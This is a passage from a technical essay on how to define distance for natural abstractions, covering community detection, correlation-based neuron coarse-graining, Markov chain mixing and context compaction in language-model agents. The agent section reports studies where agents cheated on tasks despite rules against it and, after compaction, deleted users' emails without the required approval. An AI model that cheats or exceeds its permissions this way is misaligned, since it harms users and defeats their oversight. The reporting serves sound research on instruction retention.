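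We can also use the block model to test whether communities are natural latents. Once the group labels are known, all edges are independent of each other, so the labels satisfy mediation by construction. Redundancy is harder to satisfy. Suppose we split the edges at random into two halves and treat each half as a chunk. With an average degree of 3, nodes average 1.5 edges in each half, and about 22% of nodes have none, so their groups can't be determined from that half. A network can therefore be well above the threshold and still be far from having a natural latent. Labels become redundant only when nodes have enough edges for us to identify every node's group from either half.

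### Inferring a distribution over partitions

Maximizing modularity finds groups even in networks that have none, because random networks contain chance concentrations of edges. Peixoto (2021) distinguishes descriptive methods, which look for a partition with some desired property, from inferential ones, which estimate how the network came about. Peixoto proposes asking whether a conclusion would lose its value if the network turned out to be completely random. If it would, the analysis needs an inferential method. A biologist who interprets groups of proteins as functional units is in this position, while an engineer dividing a circuit between two chips needs only a partition with few wires between them, so a descriptive method is enough.

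Inferential methods start with a generative model, a set of rules for producing networks from groups, and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each partition b given the observed network A:

P(b | A) = P(A | b) P(b) / P(A).

One can also express this in bits. A partition's description length, −log₂ P(A | b) − log₂ P(b), is the number of bits needed to specify the partition and then the network. Each bit saved doubles the partition's probability. With more groups, the edges take fewer bits to describe but the partition takes more, which protects against finding groups in noise.

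For example, a simple model of the ring of 30 cliques uses groups of equal size and specifies only how many edges are inside groups and how many are between them. The table leaves out the few bits needed to state these numbers and the group size.

| Partition | Bits for the partition | Bits for the edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 2,140 | 2,140 |
| 15 pairs of cliques | 506 | 828 | 1,334 |
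| 30 single cliques | 558 | 294 | 852 |

Treating each clique as its own group gives the shortest description, 482 bits shorter than merging the cliques into the pairs that maximize modularity, so the merged grouping has negligible probability. The advantage is about 32 bits per pair at any ring length, so this model has no resolution limit on the ring.

A more flexible block model, in which every pair of groups has its own number of edges, can have a resolution limit. Specifying these numbers takes more bits as the groups multiply, and 200 groups already have 20,100 of them, counting each group paired with itself. If all ways of distributing the edges among the pairs are equally likely, a ring of 200 cliques takes about 17,190 bits to describe with every clique separate and about 17,080 with the cliques merged in pairs. Bayesian inference therefore favors the merged pairs, even though its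 rules haven't changed. Hierarchical block models reduce the problem by using a second block model to describe the table of edge counts.

Inference also gives a probability for every partition, which shows how much to trust the best one. In an example from *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017), a partition with no communities has a high probability, but partitions into two or more groups together have about half of the total probability, so reporting only the first would leave out a roughly even chance that the network has communities.

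Researchers usually summarize such a distribution by sampling many partitions and finding the partition that agrees best with the samples. *Bayesian Testing for Exogenous Partition Structures in Stochastic Block Models* (2020) describes how to add a credible ball, the set of partitions within a certain distance of this summary that together contain, for example, 95% of the probability. The ball is informative when the samples resemble each other. When they do not, *Revealing Consensus and Dissensus between Network Partitions* (Peixoto, 2021) shows that a single summary fails, just as the average of a distribution with two peaks may lie where there is almost no probability. The alternative is to sort the sampled partitions into clusters and report a consensus for each, with its share of the probability. For the Karate Club, that could mean reporting both the factions and the division into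 leaders and followers.

How often the choice of grouping matters depends on the question. *Mesoscale structures in signed networks* (2025) compares consensus partitions with sampled partitions in networks whose edges can be positive or negative. The consensus partition and the samples had the same dominant type of structure in 96% of networks under one kind of block model and in 92% under another. This is reassuring about the general type of structure, but two partitions can share a type and still put many nodes in different groups.

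A distribution over partitions also provides a distance between nodes. Let cᵢⱼ be the share of sampled partitions in which nodes i and j are in the same group. The distance 1 − cᵢⱼ is then the probability that they are in different groups. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, because if i and k are in different groups, any third node j must be in a different group from at least one of them. Unlike hop distance, it reflects the uncertainty about whether two nodes belong together. But nodes in any two clearly separate groups are at the maximum distance of 1, so it provides chunks without a sequence of layers between them.

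### What remains in the choice of model

Unlike modularity, inference under a chosen model estimates the number of groups, gives little weight to groups that chance could explain, and assigns probabilities to near-tied partitions instead of picking one. Disagreement about which groups are real then becomes disagreement about which model to use. For example, the two versions of the block model gave different partitions of the Karate Club.

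Peixoto and Kirkley (2022) showed in *Implicit models, latent compression, intrinsic biases, and cheap lunches in community detection* that every method that maximizes a score is equivalent to inference under some generative model, even if its inventors never wrote one down. Modularity and block models can therefore be compared by the number of bits each needs to describe the same network. Across more than 500 real networks, the more flexible models generally gave shorter descriptions, and were not much worse in the few cases that suited a specialized method.

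If one model describes a network more briefly than another, different learners have a reason to prefer it, and so to find the same groups. But they can compare only models that someone has thought of, and they take the list of edges as given. The anthropologist Wayne Zachary recorded several types of social interaction between members of the Karate Club, and most researchers use a version of the network that combines them into a single kind of tie. Two observers who counted different interactions as ties could both use the best available model and still find different communities.

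## Distance built from correlation, and the problem of circularity

Many datasets, such as tables of neural recordings or survey answers, have no list of edges to show which variables are neighbors. A common solution is to measure the correlation between each pair of variables and treat strongly correlated variables as near and weakly correlated ones as far apart.

If "far" means "weakly correlated", part of the theory of natural abstractions becomes true by definition. The theory claims that in some systems most information about a variable is lost with distance while a small summary survives. But with this measure of distance, correlations fade with distance in every system, so the fading is no evidence that a system abstracts well. For example, suppose a table of pure noise has 1,000 columns of 100 independent random numbers each. The column nearest to any given one will have a correlation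 of about 0.3 with it by chance, and the correlations with the other columns, in order of distance, will fall smoothly to zero.

A finding is circular only if the definition of distance guarantees it. Defining distance by correlation does not guarantee that distances add up along paths, or that the variables between two distant chunks form a Markov blanket. Only some systems have these properties, so finding them in a system is informative.

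### Two measures of dependence

The simplest construction sets the distance between X and Y to −ln|ρ|, where ρ is their correlation. The distance is 0 when the correlation is perfect and infinite when there is none. As with the noisy relays between A and B, these distances add along the paths of a tree if the variables are all yes/no or jointly Gaussian. If every edge also has the same correlation, the data alone are enough to recover the hop distances.

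Outside trees, the rule can violate the triangle inequality. The total of two dice has a correlation of 0.71 with each die, so it is 0.35 away from both, but the dice are independent and therefore infinitely far apart. The rule can also miss nonlinear dependence. If X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it has zero correlation with its own square.

Variation of information avoids both problems. It adds up what each variable leaves unknown about the other:

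VI(X, Y) = H(X | Y) + H(Y | X).

This is a metric if we treat variables that determine each other as the same. The triangle inequality holds because working out X from Z takes no more extra information than working out Y from Z and then X from Y.

Under the variation of information, H(X|Y) + H(Y|X), any two variables with little uncertainty are close together, even if they are independent. A coin that lands heads 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.081 bits, so two such coins flipped independently are only 0.16 bits apart. Two fair bits that agree 90% of the time are 0.94 bits apart. The usual fix is to divide by the joint entropy H(X, Y), which gives a metric that runs from 0 to 1. The independent coins are then 1 apart, the maximum, and the fair bits are 0.64 apart.

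| Pair | −ln\|ρ\| | Variation of information (bits) | Normalized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin and the clerks' first sheet | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Fair coin and the clerks' tenth sheet | 2.23 | 1.98 | 0.996 |
| Two independent coins with 1% heads | infinite | 0.16 | 1 |
| X from {−1, 0, 1} and its square | infinite | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Along the line of clerks, the normalized version reaches 0.96 by the fifth sheet, so it hardly separates moderately far sheets from very far ones. The distance −ln|ρ| keeps growing by 0.22 per sheet, but its large values are hard to estimate. If the true correlation is 0.05 and the measurement error is 0.03, the estimated distance could easily be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.9.

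### What pairwise distances miss

Let X and Y be independent fair coin flips, and let Z = X xor Y, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. Knowing X alone leaves Z at 50/50, and so does knowing Y alone. Every pair is independent, so all three distances are at their maximum under any rule based on pairwise dependence. Yet any two of the variables determine the third, so the three together have 2 bits of entropy instead of 3.

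This matters for natural latents because mediation is a condition on all the chunks together. Suppose X, Y and Z are the chunks. Since X and Y are independent, a latent that can be computed from X alone and also from Y alone must be constant. Conditioning on a constant leaves the three variables dependent, so no natural latent exists, and this can't be seen from a table of pairwise distances. Merging X and Y into one chunk also changes the distances abruptly. X and Y are each at normalized distance 1 from Z, but the merged chunk determines Z and is at distance 0.5 from it.

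Comparing larger groups does not fully solve this. If a tenth bit records whether the sum of nine independent fair bits is odd, any nine of the ten bits are independent, so the dependence appears only when all ten are examined together.

One way to test for such structure is to build the least structured model that matches all the pairwise correlations, then check whether it correctly predicts how triples of variables behave. In the xor example it fails, because it predicts three independent bits. Meshulam and Bialek's review, *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), reports that models of this kind, sometimes with modest additions, accurately predict the higher-order correlations in groups of about 100 neurons. Pairwise information therefore seems to capture most of the structure in those recordings.

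### Coarse-graining more than 1,000 mouse neurons

*Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons* (Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues, 2018) tests correlation as a substitute for distance. The researchers recorded 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation and memory, as the mouse ran along a virtual track. A microscope detected a protein that fluoresces when a neuron is active. The researchers wanted to apply renormalization, but a neuron can connect to others across the whole half-millimeter field of view, so physical proximity was a poor guide to which neurons influence each other. In systems with local interactions, the strongest correlations are usually between spatial neighbors. The researchers reversed this reasoning and treated the most correlated neurons as neighbors.

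Their algorithm calculates the correlations between all 1.1 million pairs of neurons, joins the most correlated pair, then joins the most correlated pair among the remaining neurons, and continues until every neuron has a partner. The summed activity of each pair becomes a new variable. Repeating the procedure on these sums gives clusters of 4, 8, 16 and eventually 256 neurons. Variation of information would have been a bad choice here, because almost all of the neurons were active less than 10% of the time and any two quiet neurons would have looked close.

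A longer paper on the same experiment, *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2019), reports how the clusters change with their size K. The variance of a cluster's activity grew like K^1.4, between the K¹ of independent neurons and the K² of perfectly correlated ones. The probability that a whole cluster was silent fell like exp(−aK^0.88), more slowly than the exp(−aK) of independent neurons. Larger clusters also fluctuated more slowly. The time over which their activity stayed correlated with itself grew like K^0.16, so it roughly doubled from clusters of 2 neurons to clusters of 256.

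The procedure could account for only some of this. When two variables with equal variance and correlation c are added, the variance of the sum is 2(1 + c) times that of either one, so an algorithm that looks for correlated partners will tend to produce an exponent above 1. An exponent of 1.4 at every scale means that the variance grows by a factor of 2.64 at every doubling, or c ≈ 0.32. Clusters of 128 neurons were therefore about as well correlated with their best available partners as single neurons were, which the algorithm does not guarantee. When Meshulam and colleagues shifted each neuron's recording by a random amount of time, which destroys real correlations between neurons but leaves chance ones, the variance grew almost exactly in proportion to K.

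The result on fluctuation times is less circular, because the algorithm used only correlations between neurons at the same moment. Grouping correlated variables should still make larger clusters fluctuate somewhat more slowly, so the informative result is that the times followed a power law.

The microscope images also gave the physical distances between the neurons. In the first round, the algorithm joined 21% of the neurons with their nearest physical neighbor, and about half with a neuron within 15.5 micrometers, twice the average distance to the nearest neighbor. But by clusters of 16, the members were spread across the tissue almost as widely as neurons chosen at random. Some of the early pairing of nearby neurons might come from light leaking from one cell into the signal of another where cells overlap in the image, although the researchers checked most of the signals by eye to prevent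 this.

The mouse's position on the track was a better match. About half of the neurons were place cells, which are active only when the animal is in a particular place. The algorithm had no access to the mouse's position, yet it tended to join place cells for nearby places. Meshulam and colleagues found that after several rounds, essentially every cluster responded to a particular place. The clusters thus kept information about the mouse's position, which can be measured separately from the neural activity.

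However, position does not fully explain the correlations between the neurons. If it did, the neurons would be independent of each other at any given position. The researchers simulated such a population, with the same place cells and the same runs along the track. In the simulation, the variance and the probability of silence no longer followed power laws, departing from them at clusters of about 18 neurons, roughly the number of place cells whose active regions overlap. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* reports that, for about 100 hippocampal neurons, a model of this kind badly underestimates the correlations among triples of neurons.

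### Hidden inputs as an alternative explanation

Physicists expect power laws like these at a critical point, a boundary between two kinds of collective behavior where fluctuations occur at all scales. Meshulam and colleagues suggested that the hippocampus might operate near one. In *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020) proposed a simpler explanation, in which the neurons respond to the same unobserved inputs without interacting with each other. These inputs might be the animal's arousal or the position of its head.

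They simulated 1,024 neurons that responded with random strengths to ten slowly varying hidden inputs, and applied the same pairing algorithm.

| Exponent | Independent neurons | Recordings from three mice | Simulation with hidden inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of a cluster | 1 | 1.40, 1.56, 1.73 | 1.37 |
| Probability of silence | 1 | 0.88, 0.89, 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Correlation time | 0 | 0.16, 0.17, 0.34 | 0.27 |

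Morrell and colleagues describe the agreement as within experimental error. This overstates the agreement for the probability of silence, where the gap between 0.84 and the first mouse's 0.88 is four times either figure's stated error. But the simulation reproduces the overall pattern without any interactions. It needs about five or more hidden inputs, and place cells alone do not produce the scaling.

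Hidden inputs would partly suit the theory of abstraction. The simulated neurons are independent given the ten inputs, so the inputs satisfy mediation by construction and summarize 1,024 variables compactly. But the distance does not suit the theory, because two neurons are strongly correlated if they respond to the inputs in similar ways, and no influence passes from one to the other through the neurons between them. The clusters group neurons by similarity, but the layers around a neuron do not mediate between it and the rest of the network.

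*Testing the critical brain hypothesis using a phenomelogical renormalization group* (Nicoletti, Suweis and Maritan, 2020) tests the method on models with known behavior. In one, each of 1,600 sites is on or off, active sites switch on their neighbors, and activity persists only if it spreads fast enough. When the spreading rate was 10% above the critical value, the variance and the probability of silence still followed power laws, although other measures did not. So power laws in these two quantities are not enough to show that a system is critical. Rewiring 1% of the links to add long-range connections did not change the results.

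Nicoletti and colleagues also tried a single shared input. At each moment, all neurons have the same probability of being active, drawn at random between 0 and 1, so every pair has a correlation of ⅓. The pairing algorithm gave no false sign of criticality, because all possible partners are equally correlated and the variance does not follow a power law. The variance grows by a factor of 2.7 from one neuron to two, but by nearly 4 from 128 to 256, because large clusters average out their private noise and become almost identical. A second version of the method, which keeps the combinations of neurons that vary the most, did give a misleading sign of criticality. A single shared input is thus fairly easy to distinguish from the mouse data, but the ten inputs of Morrell and colleagues are much harder to distinguish from it.

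The review by Meshulam and Bialek replies that models with a few hidden inputs generally produce only approximate scaling and do not explain why the exponents should be similar in different animals. *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) applied the same pairing across the mouse brain and, according to the review, found similar scaling in sixteen regions. The review also describes later work by Munn and colleagues that found similar growth in variance in worms, flies, zebrafish, mice and macaques. Shared inputs could exist in all these animals, but it would be surprising if they produced such similar exponents each time.

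The other reply is that interactions and hidden inputs are not always distinct explanations. A model in which neurons influence each other in pairs is mathematically equivalent to one in which they respond independently to fluctuating hidden inputs, though this generally requires one input per neuron. We can't tell from recordings alone which description is the real mechanism, but recordings can help determine how many inputs are necessary. Hidden inputs summarize the activity only if there are far fewer of them than neurons, such as ten for a thousand neurons.

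Later work has shown that the results also depend on the width of the time bins in which researchers count spikes. Two neurons that always fire 20 milliseconds apart are strongly correlated in bins of 100 milliseconds but not in bins of 10, so the bin width is part of the definition of distance. Nascimento, Castro and Cambrainha (2025), in *The phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality*, simulated two networks of 10,000 neurons with known critical points and analyzed 256 neurons from each. In one of them, bins of 25 milliseconds produced false signs of criticality when the network was too quiet, and bins of 120 milliseconds did so when it was too active. Bins proportional to the average time between a neuron's spikes removed the problem, and the clearest signs then appeared only close to the critical point. The variance exponent from the pairing algorithm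 was less precise.

Researchers still apply the method to human brain scans. *Early psychosis shows deviations in scaling behaviour within a critical regime* (2026) warns that identifying separate neural events in such scans depends strongly on how one converts the continuous signal into "on" and "off". For the mouse neurons, Meshulam and colleagues got the same exponents from the continuous and on/off signals, so at least this choice did not drive their result.

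### Ways to break the circle

A correlation distance can support a claim about a system if it passes a test that it could have failed. One such test checks whether the distances between any four variables A, B, C and D fit a tree. The variables can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the distances within the two pairs. If the variables belong to a tree and distances add along its paths, the two largest sums are equal.

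For example, suppose A and B are noisy copies of a hidden variable U, and C and D are noisy copies of another, V. Each copy has a correlation of 0.9 with its source, and U and V have a correlation of 0.5. With −ln|ρ| as the distance, the sum for AB and CD is 0.42, and the other two sums are both 1.81. Now suppose four Gaussian variables form a ring, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbors. Opposite variables then have a correlation of 0.37. The two ways of pairing neighbors each give a sum of 1.39, and pairing opposites gives 2.01. The two largest sums differ, so the test fails.

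The test needs at least four variables, because the distances among any three variables fit on a star with three arms if they obey the triangle inequality. Passing the test does not show that the system has a useful range of distances. If one hidden input drives every variable, the input is the center of a star-shaped tree, so all three sums are equal and the system passes.

Low-dimensional embedding, an idea Meshulam and colleagues credit to Marcelo Magnasco, tests whether neurons can be given coordinates in a space of a few dimensions so that correlation falls steadily with distance. For 1,485 neurons in three dimensions, 4,455 coordinates would have to account for 1.1 million correlations, so a good fit would be a real finding. The neurons in Nicoletti and colleagues' shared-input model would fit badly, because all pairs are equally correlated and three-dimensional space has room for only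 four points at equal distances from each other. An embedding would also provide a space in which to look for layers and separated chunks, which the pairing algorithm does not.

Testing on held-out data guards against chance correlations. In the table of random numbers, a column's nearest neighbor has a correlation of about 0.3 in the first 100 rows, but in 100 new rows it will usually be within 0.1 of zero. With neurons, one could choose the pairs from the first half of a recording and measure the clusters in the second. Some circularity remains, because any stable correlation will reappear in new data, whatever its cause. Holding out a quantity that the distance was not built from, such as correlations among triples or between different moments, is more informative.

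For natural abstractions, the best quantity to hold out is conditional dependence. One would choose two chunks that are far apart and check whether knowing the variables between them removes any remaining dependence. The same check should be run with a random set of variables of the same size. In the simulation by Morrell and colleagues, I expect a random set to do about as well as the layer between the chunks, because every neuron gives some information about the hidden inputs.

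Interventions can separate direct influence from shared input. If stimulating one neuron never changes another, their correlation must come from somewhere else. In the xor example, setting X at random leaves Z at 50/50, so an experimenter who looked only at averages would miss the connection, even though flipping X while holding Y fixed always flips Z.

Experimenters can also control a suspected shared input. If neurons in the retina were correlated only because they respond to the same scene, their responses at any given moment of a repeated movie should be independent across showings. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* reports that some pairs behaved this way, but many were more strongly correlated at particular moments than overall. This rules out the movie as the only source of correlation, though the neurons could still share other inputs inside the retina.

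The last option is to compare the constructed distance with one measured independently, as Meshulam and colleagues did with the positions of the neurons. *Robust Latent Variable Graphical Models* (2026) uses anatomy in the same way to check networks of links between human brain regions. A method that ignores hidden inputs has to represent activity shared by large parts of the brain as direct links, which makes distant regions look like neighbors. Apart from links between matching regions on the left and right, links longer than 75 millimeters made up 24–27% of the network for methods without hidden inputs and 17% for a method that included them. The method with hidden inputs also found 75% of the 54 links between matching regions, compared with 58–62% for the others. A lower share of long links is not always more accurate, because the brain does have some long connections, but merely discarding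 long links would not have found more of the matching pairs.

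## Separation in time and mixing

Elapsed time avoids the circularity of correlation distances because a clock measures it without using the data. It also applies to systems with no spatial layout, such as a friendship network or a running program. Two moments are far apart when many steps separate them, and successive snapshots of the whole system replace nested shells in space.

A snapshot is a Markov blanket between past and future if it contains everything through which the past can affect the future. A photograph of a billiard table is not enough, because it shows the balls' positions but not their velocities, so a second photograph from an instant earlier would improve a forecast of their motion. Once the snapshot includes velocities, the earlier photograph adds nothing, and the snapshots form a Markov chain.

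In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth applies this to a sealed box of gas, where each snapshot records the state of every molecule. The dynamics conserve the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, so that information survives, while chaos destroys the rest. If each collision multiplies a small error in direction by ten, a forecast ten collisions ahead needs the starting angle to ten more decimal places. *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* explains that large-scale forecasts of anything except conserved quantities come to depend on ever finer digits in this way.

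### Total variation distance, mixing time and the spectral gap

Suppose a Markov chain has finitely many states and the same transition probabilities at every step. A stationary distribution π is one that a step of the chain leaves unchanged. If the chain can get from any state to any other, and the possible return times to a state have no common divisor greater than 1, its distribution approaches π from every starting state.

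Total variation distance measures how close it has come. For two distributions μ and ν,

TV(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(x) − ν(x)|,

where the sum runs over the states. This equals the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no state in common. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the chain is within ¼ of π, whatever its starting state. The choice of ¼ is a convention, and after ℓ mixing times the distance is at most 2^(−ℓ).

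The spectral gap describes the slowest part of this process. Some patterns of values over the states keep their shape from step to step and only shrink, each by its own factor, called an eigenvalue. The constant pattern has eigenvalue 1. The gap γ is 1 minus the largest of the others, ignoring signs, and 1/γ is the relaxation time. For a reversible chain, whose equilibrium statistics look the same run backwards, no quantity measured now has a correlation above (1 − γ)ᵗ with any quantity measured t steps later. The relaxation time also bounds the mixing time:

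(1/γ − 1) ln 2 ≤ mixing time ≤ (1/γ) ln(4/π_min),

where π_min is the smallest probability that π gives to any state.

### A chain with two wells

A particle is in one of two wells, each with 16 numbered positions. At every step, it switches to the other well with probability 0.001 and, independently, jumps to a random position number with probability ½. All 32 states are equally likely at the start.

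The probability that the particle is in its starting well after t steps is ½ + ½ × 0.998ᵗ. This is the same formula as for the clerks, with a much smaller error rate. The table shows how much information a later snapshot contains about the first.

| Steps | Chance of being in the starting well | Bits about the starting well | Bits about the starting position number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 4 |
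| 1 | 99.9% | 0.989 | 1.171 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.955 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.920 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 90.9% | 0.561 | about 0 |
| 500 | 68.4% | 0.100 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 56.8% | 0.013 | about 0 |
| 2,000 | 50.9% | 0.0002 | about 0 |

The eigenvalues are 1, 0.998, 0.5 and 0.499. The gap between the two largest is 0.002, so the relaxation time is 500 steps. The mixing time is 347 steps, just above the lower bound of 346 and far below the upper bound of about 2,430. A particle confined to one well would mix within it in 2 steps.

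The starting well is a good abstraction only at intermediate times. After one step, a good summary of the start must also include the position number. Between about 10 and 100 steps, the well is nearly the only thing about the start worth knowing. After 2,000 steps, nothing about the start is worth knowing.

Treating two snapshots as chunks and the starting well as the candidate natural latent makes this precise. The mediation error is the information the snapshots still share about position, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty about the starting well after seeing the later snapshot. Their sum is smallest, about 0.05 bits, when the snapshots are five steps apart. At one step it is 1.18 bits, nearly all from shared information about position, and at 100 steps it is 0.44 bits, all from switching between wells.

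Unlike in most physical wells, the chance of switching in this example doesn't depend on position, so the label "left" or "right" is a Markov chain by itself. A real particle is more likely to cross when it is near the barrier, so its position would help predict the next few steps.

### Useful abstractions at finite distances

The Telephone Theorem describes the limit of infinitely many blankets, where information about the well is lost. Critics of the theorem raised this same objection about finite distances, using the example of a gear seen from another galaxy.

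*Natural Abstractions* also raises the question of whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or shade into each other. For a Markov chain, the relaxation times show which is the case. In the two-well chain, the slowest pattern relaxes in 500 steps and all the others in about 2. This gap creates a plateau, a range of times over which the chain has lost the information about where in the well it started but keeps nearly all the information about which well it started in.

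Other chains have no plateau. Suppose a walker on a ring of 1,000 sites stays put half the time and otherwise steps left or right with equal probability. The slowest patterns relax in about 101,000, 25,000, 11,000 and 6,300 steps, with no large break in the sequence. The starting site predicts the walker's position less and less precisely, to within about 7 sites after 100 steps and about 70 after 10,000. The ring could be divided into ten regions, with the region used as a summary, but the dynamics give no reason to choose ten regions rather than eleven.

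A system can also have several plateaus. A gear's temperature might last for minutes, its rotation for hours and its shape for centuries, and each would be a good abstraction over its own range of times. The objection therefore applies more to the infinite limit than to the idea of information at a distance. A definition that uses a finite distance must specify how far away the information has to matter, and it will give a sharp set of abstractions only where the timescales separate.

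### Chains that never mix

If the probability of switching wells is exactly zero, the states fall into two separate components. The mixing time is infinite, and the state always retains the bit that identifies the starting well. Conserved quantities divide a system in the same way. A sealed gas, for example, never reaches a state with a different energy. In contrast, a walker who must move at every step on a ring with an even number of sites always switches between even and odd sites. Anyone who knows the current site and the number of steps can therefore tell whether the starting site was even.

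In other chains, the particle enters a state it can't leave, called an absorbing state. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 to 9 chips, each number equally likely, and bets one chip at a time on a fair coin until reaching 0 or 10. The chance of ending with 10 is the starting number divided by 10. The final state provides only about 0.21 of the 3.17 bits needed to specify the starting number.

The gambler also illustrates a reader's comment on *The Telephone Theorem*. The theorem finds a summary of the late snapshot for inferring the first one. The reader objected that this does not show which details of the present we can discard when predicting distant things. The summary for inferring the past and the summary for predicting the future are the same for a reversible chain in equilibrium, because its first and last snapshots are interchangeable, but they differ for the gambler. We need to know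 only whether the gambler is broke at the end to infer the start, but we need the exact number of chips at the start to predict the end, since each number gives different odds.

The third case is an environment whose rules drift. Suppose the wells cool, so that the probability of switching starts at 0.001 and falls by 1% at each step. The particle then switches only 0.1 times on average over all future time, and about 0.56 bits of information about the starting well are never lost. An observer who measured the switching rate early on and assumed it was fixed would wrongly predict that all the information would be gone by step 2,000. A drifting chain may have no stationary distribution to approach, but we can still start two copies in different states and measure the total variation distance between their distributions.

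### Agent trajectories, logs and resets

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly sends text to a language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Its trajectory is a long sequence of messages, commands and results. The number of steps between two points in the trajectory is a reliable measure of distance only if the snapshots are complete.

The model's current input is an incomplete snapshot. An agent may write a note to a file at step 10 and read it at step 5,000, which links the two steps directly. As with the photograph of the billiard table, the missing information has to be added, here the files and anything else the agent can consult. The note then stays unchanged from one snapshot to the next, like the coin that the clerks always copy correctly.

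The model's input also has a maximum length, called the context window. Within it, distance can matter very little. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 facts about drugs, which filled 97.5% of its window, and it answered every test question correctly. On other tasks, performance drops with distance inside a text.

The large losses come when the context window fills up. Most agents then use compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the history. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90–99% of the text and that different runs may keep different information. This inconsistency is evidence against treating the summary as a natural abstraction, because different observers should agree on a natural abstraction.

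If the agent has no other record, the summary is a Markov blanket between everything before it and everything after. *KVMem* (2026) states that two different histories can produce the same summary, and no later step can then distinguish them. By the data processing inequality, summarizing the summary can't restore what the first one left out.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, prove that compaction is equivalent to a known communication problem, in which one person sees the history and sends a single message to a second, who must answer a question the first did not know in advance. For a given set of questions and error rate, the smallest adequate summary is exactly as long as the shortest such message. They also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 items, after telling it that every later question would be whether an item was on the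 list. The answers were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size, so the service lost information that its summary had room to keep.

Agents often store the full transcript but do not normally work from it. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that rebuilding a 100,000-token summary from an 800,000-token history (a token is a word or part of a word) would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes per query with Claude Fable 5. Agents therefore build each summary from the previous one, so the summaries form a chain like the clerks'.

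### What agents retain across summaries

Several experiments from 2026 measure the losses along this chain. Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual project rules in a simulated conversation of 88 turns, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the default 3. The summaries preserved 91% of the rules after one compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. The model kept working with no sign of doubt and broke the rules missing from its summaries. Its behavior returned to ordinary defaults, which correspond to the stationary distribution because they don't depend on the starting instructions.

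Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested longer chains with more capable agents. In one set of tasks, the agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a rule is lost it rarely returns, because nothing in the task states it again. The models differed greatly, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. These averages may therefore overstate the decay in any one model, since models that compact more often supply more of the late summaries.

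Agents started to cheat before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not explain when the cheating began. The task scores of the two models with the largest windows changed little with the number of compactions. The agents' progress was on disk, where they could read it again, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

The same difference appeared in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. They dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Existing code shows what the user wanted built but rarely what the user prohibited.

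Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much lower retention, 17% on average, for instructions such as "ask before deleting anything". Their test was harsher, since they inserted one instruction into about 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated material and used mainly smaller models. It still shows that recency is a poor measure of relevance. When they kept only the last five turns, they lost every instruction given at the start. In coding sessions with naturally occurring instructions, keeping the last five turns preserved 17.5% of them, partly because some agents had repeated the instruction while working.

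They also tested the effect on behavior, using an agent instructed to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. In 100 sessions, it never deleted emails without permission before compaction, but it did in 30 of them afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user repeated it after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13, so losing the instruction explained much but not all of the problem.

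Storing instructions separately works much better than relying on summaries to keep them. Wang and colleagues extracted the instructions and attached them to every new summary, which raised retention above 90%. Zahn and Chana kept facts in an external database that the model could query, and recovered all of them.

However, saving an agent's full history brings two distant moments close together only if the agent finds and uses the relevant part. Salle and colleagues wrote the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model did measurably better than it did with ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

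## Distance between words and passages in text

The words in a text are in order, so the simplest distance between two of them is the number of tokens from one to the other. Another distance is the number of links between two words in a diagram of the sentence's grammar. A coarser rule treats two passages as near if they belong to the same document. One can also learn a vector for each word and treat words with similar vectors as near.

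Distance in words and distance in grammar can disagree even within a sentence. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, use the example "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". "Australian" is two words from "discovers", and "telescope" is three words from it. But "telescope" has a direct grammatical link to "discovers", while "Australian" connects to it only through "scientist".

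### Chains and trees

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, compared how fast the information shared by two symbols falls with distance in two kinds of random text. In one kind, a Markov source, the symbols form a Markov chain, as the heads and tails do in the clerks' records of the first coin. In those records, the correlation between symbols d places apart is 0.8ᵈ, so the information they share falls exponentially, roughly in proportion to 0.64ᵈ.

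Lin and Tegmark proved that the mutual information between two symbols falls exponentially with the distance between them for every finite Markov source that mixes. The same holds when the visible text is a noisy readout of a hidden Markov chain that mixes, because by the data processing inequality two visible symbols cannot share more information than the hidden states behind them. If the chain does not mix, the information may level off at a constant, but it never falls as a power law.

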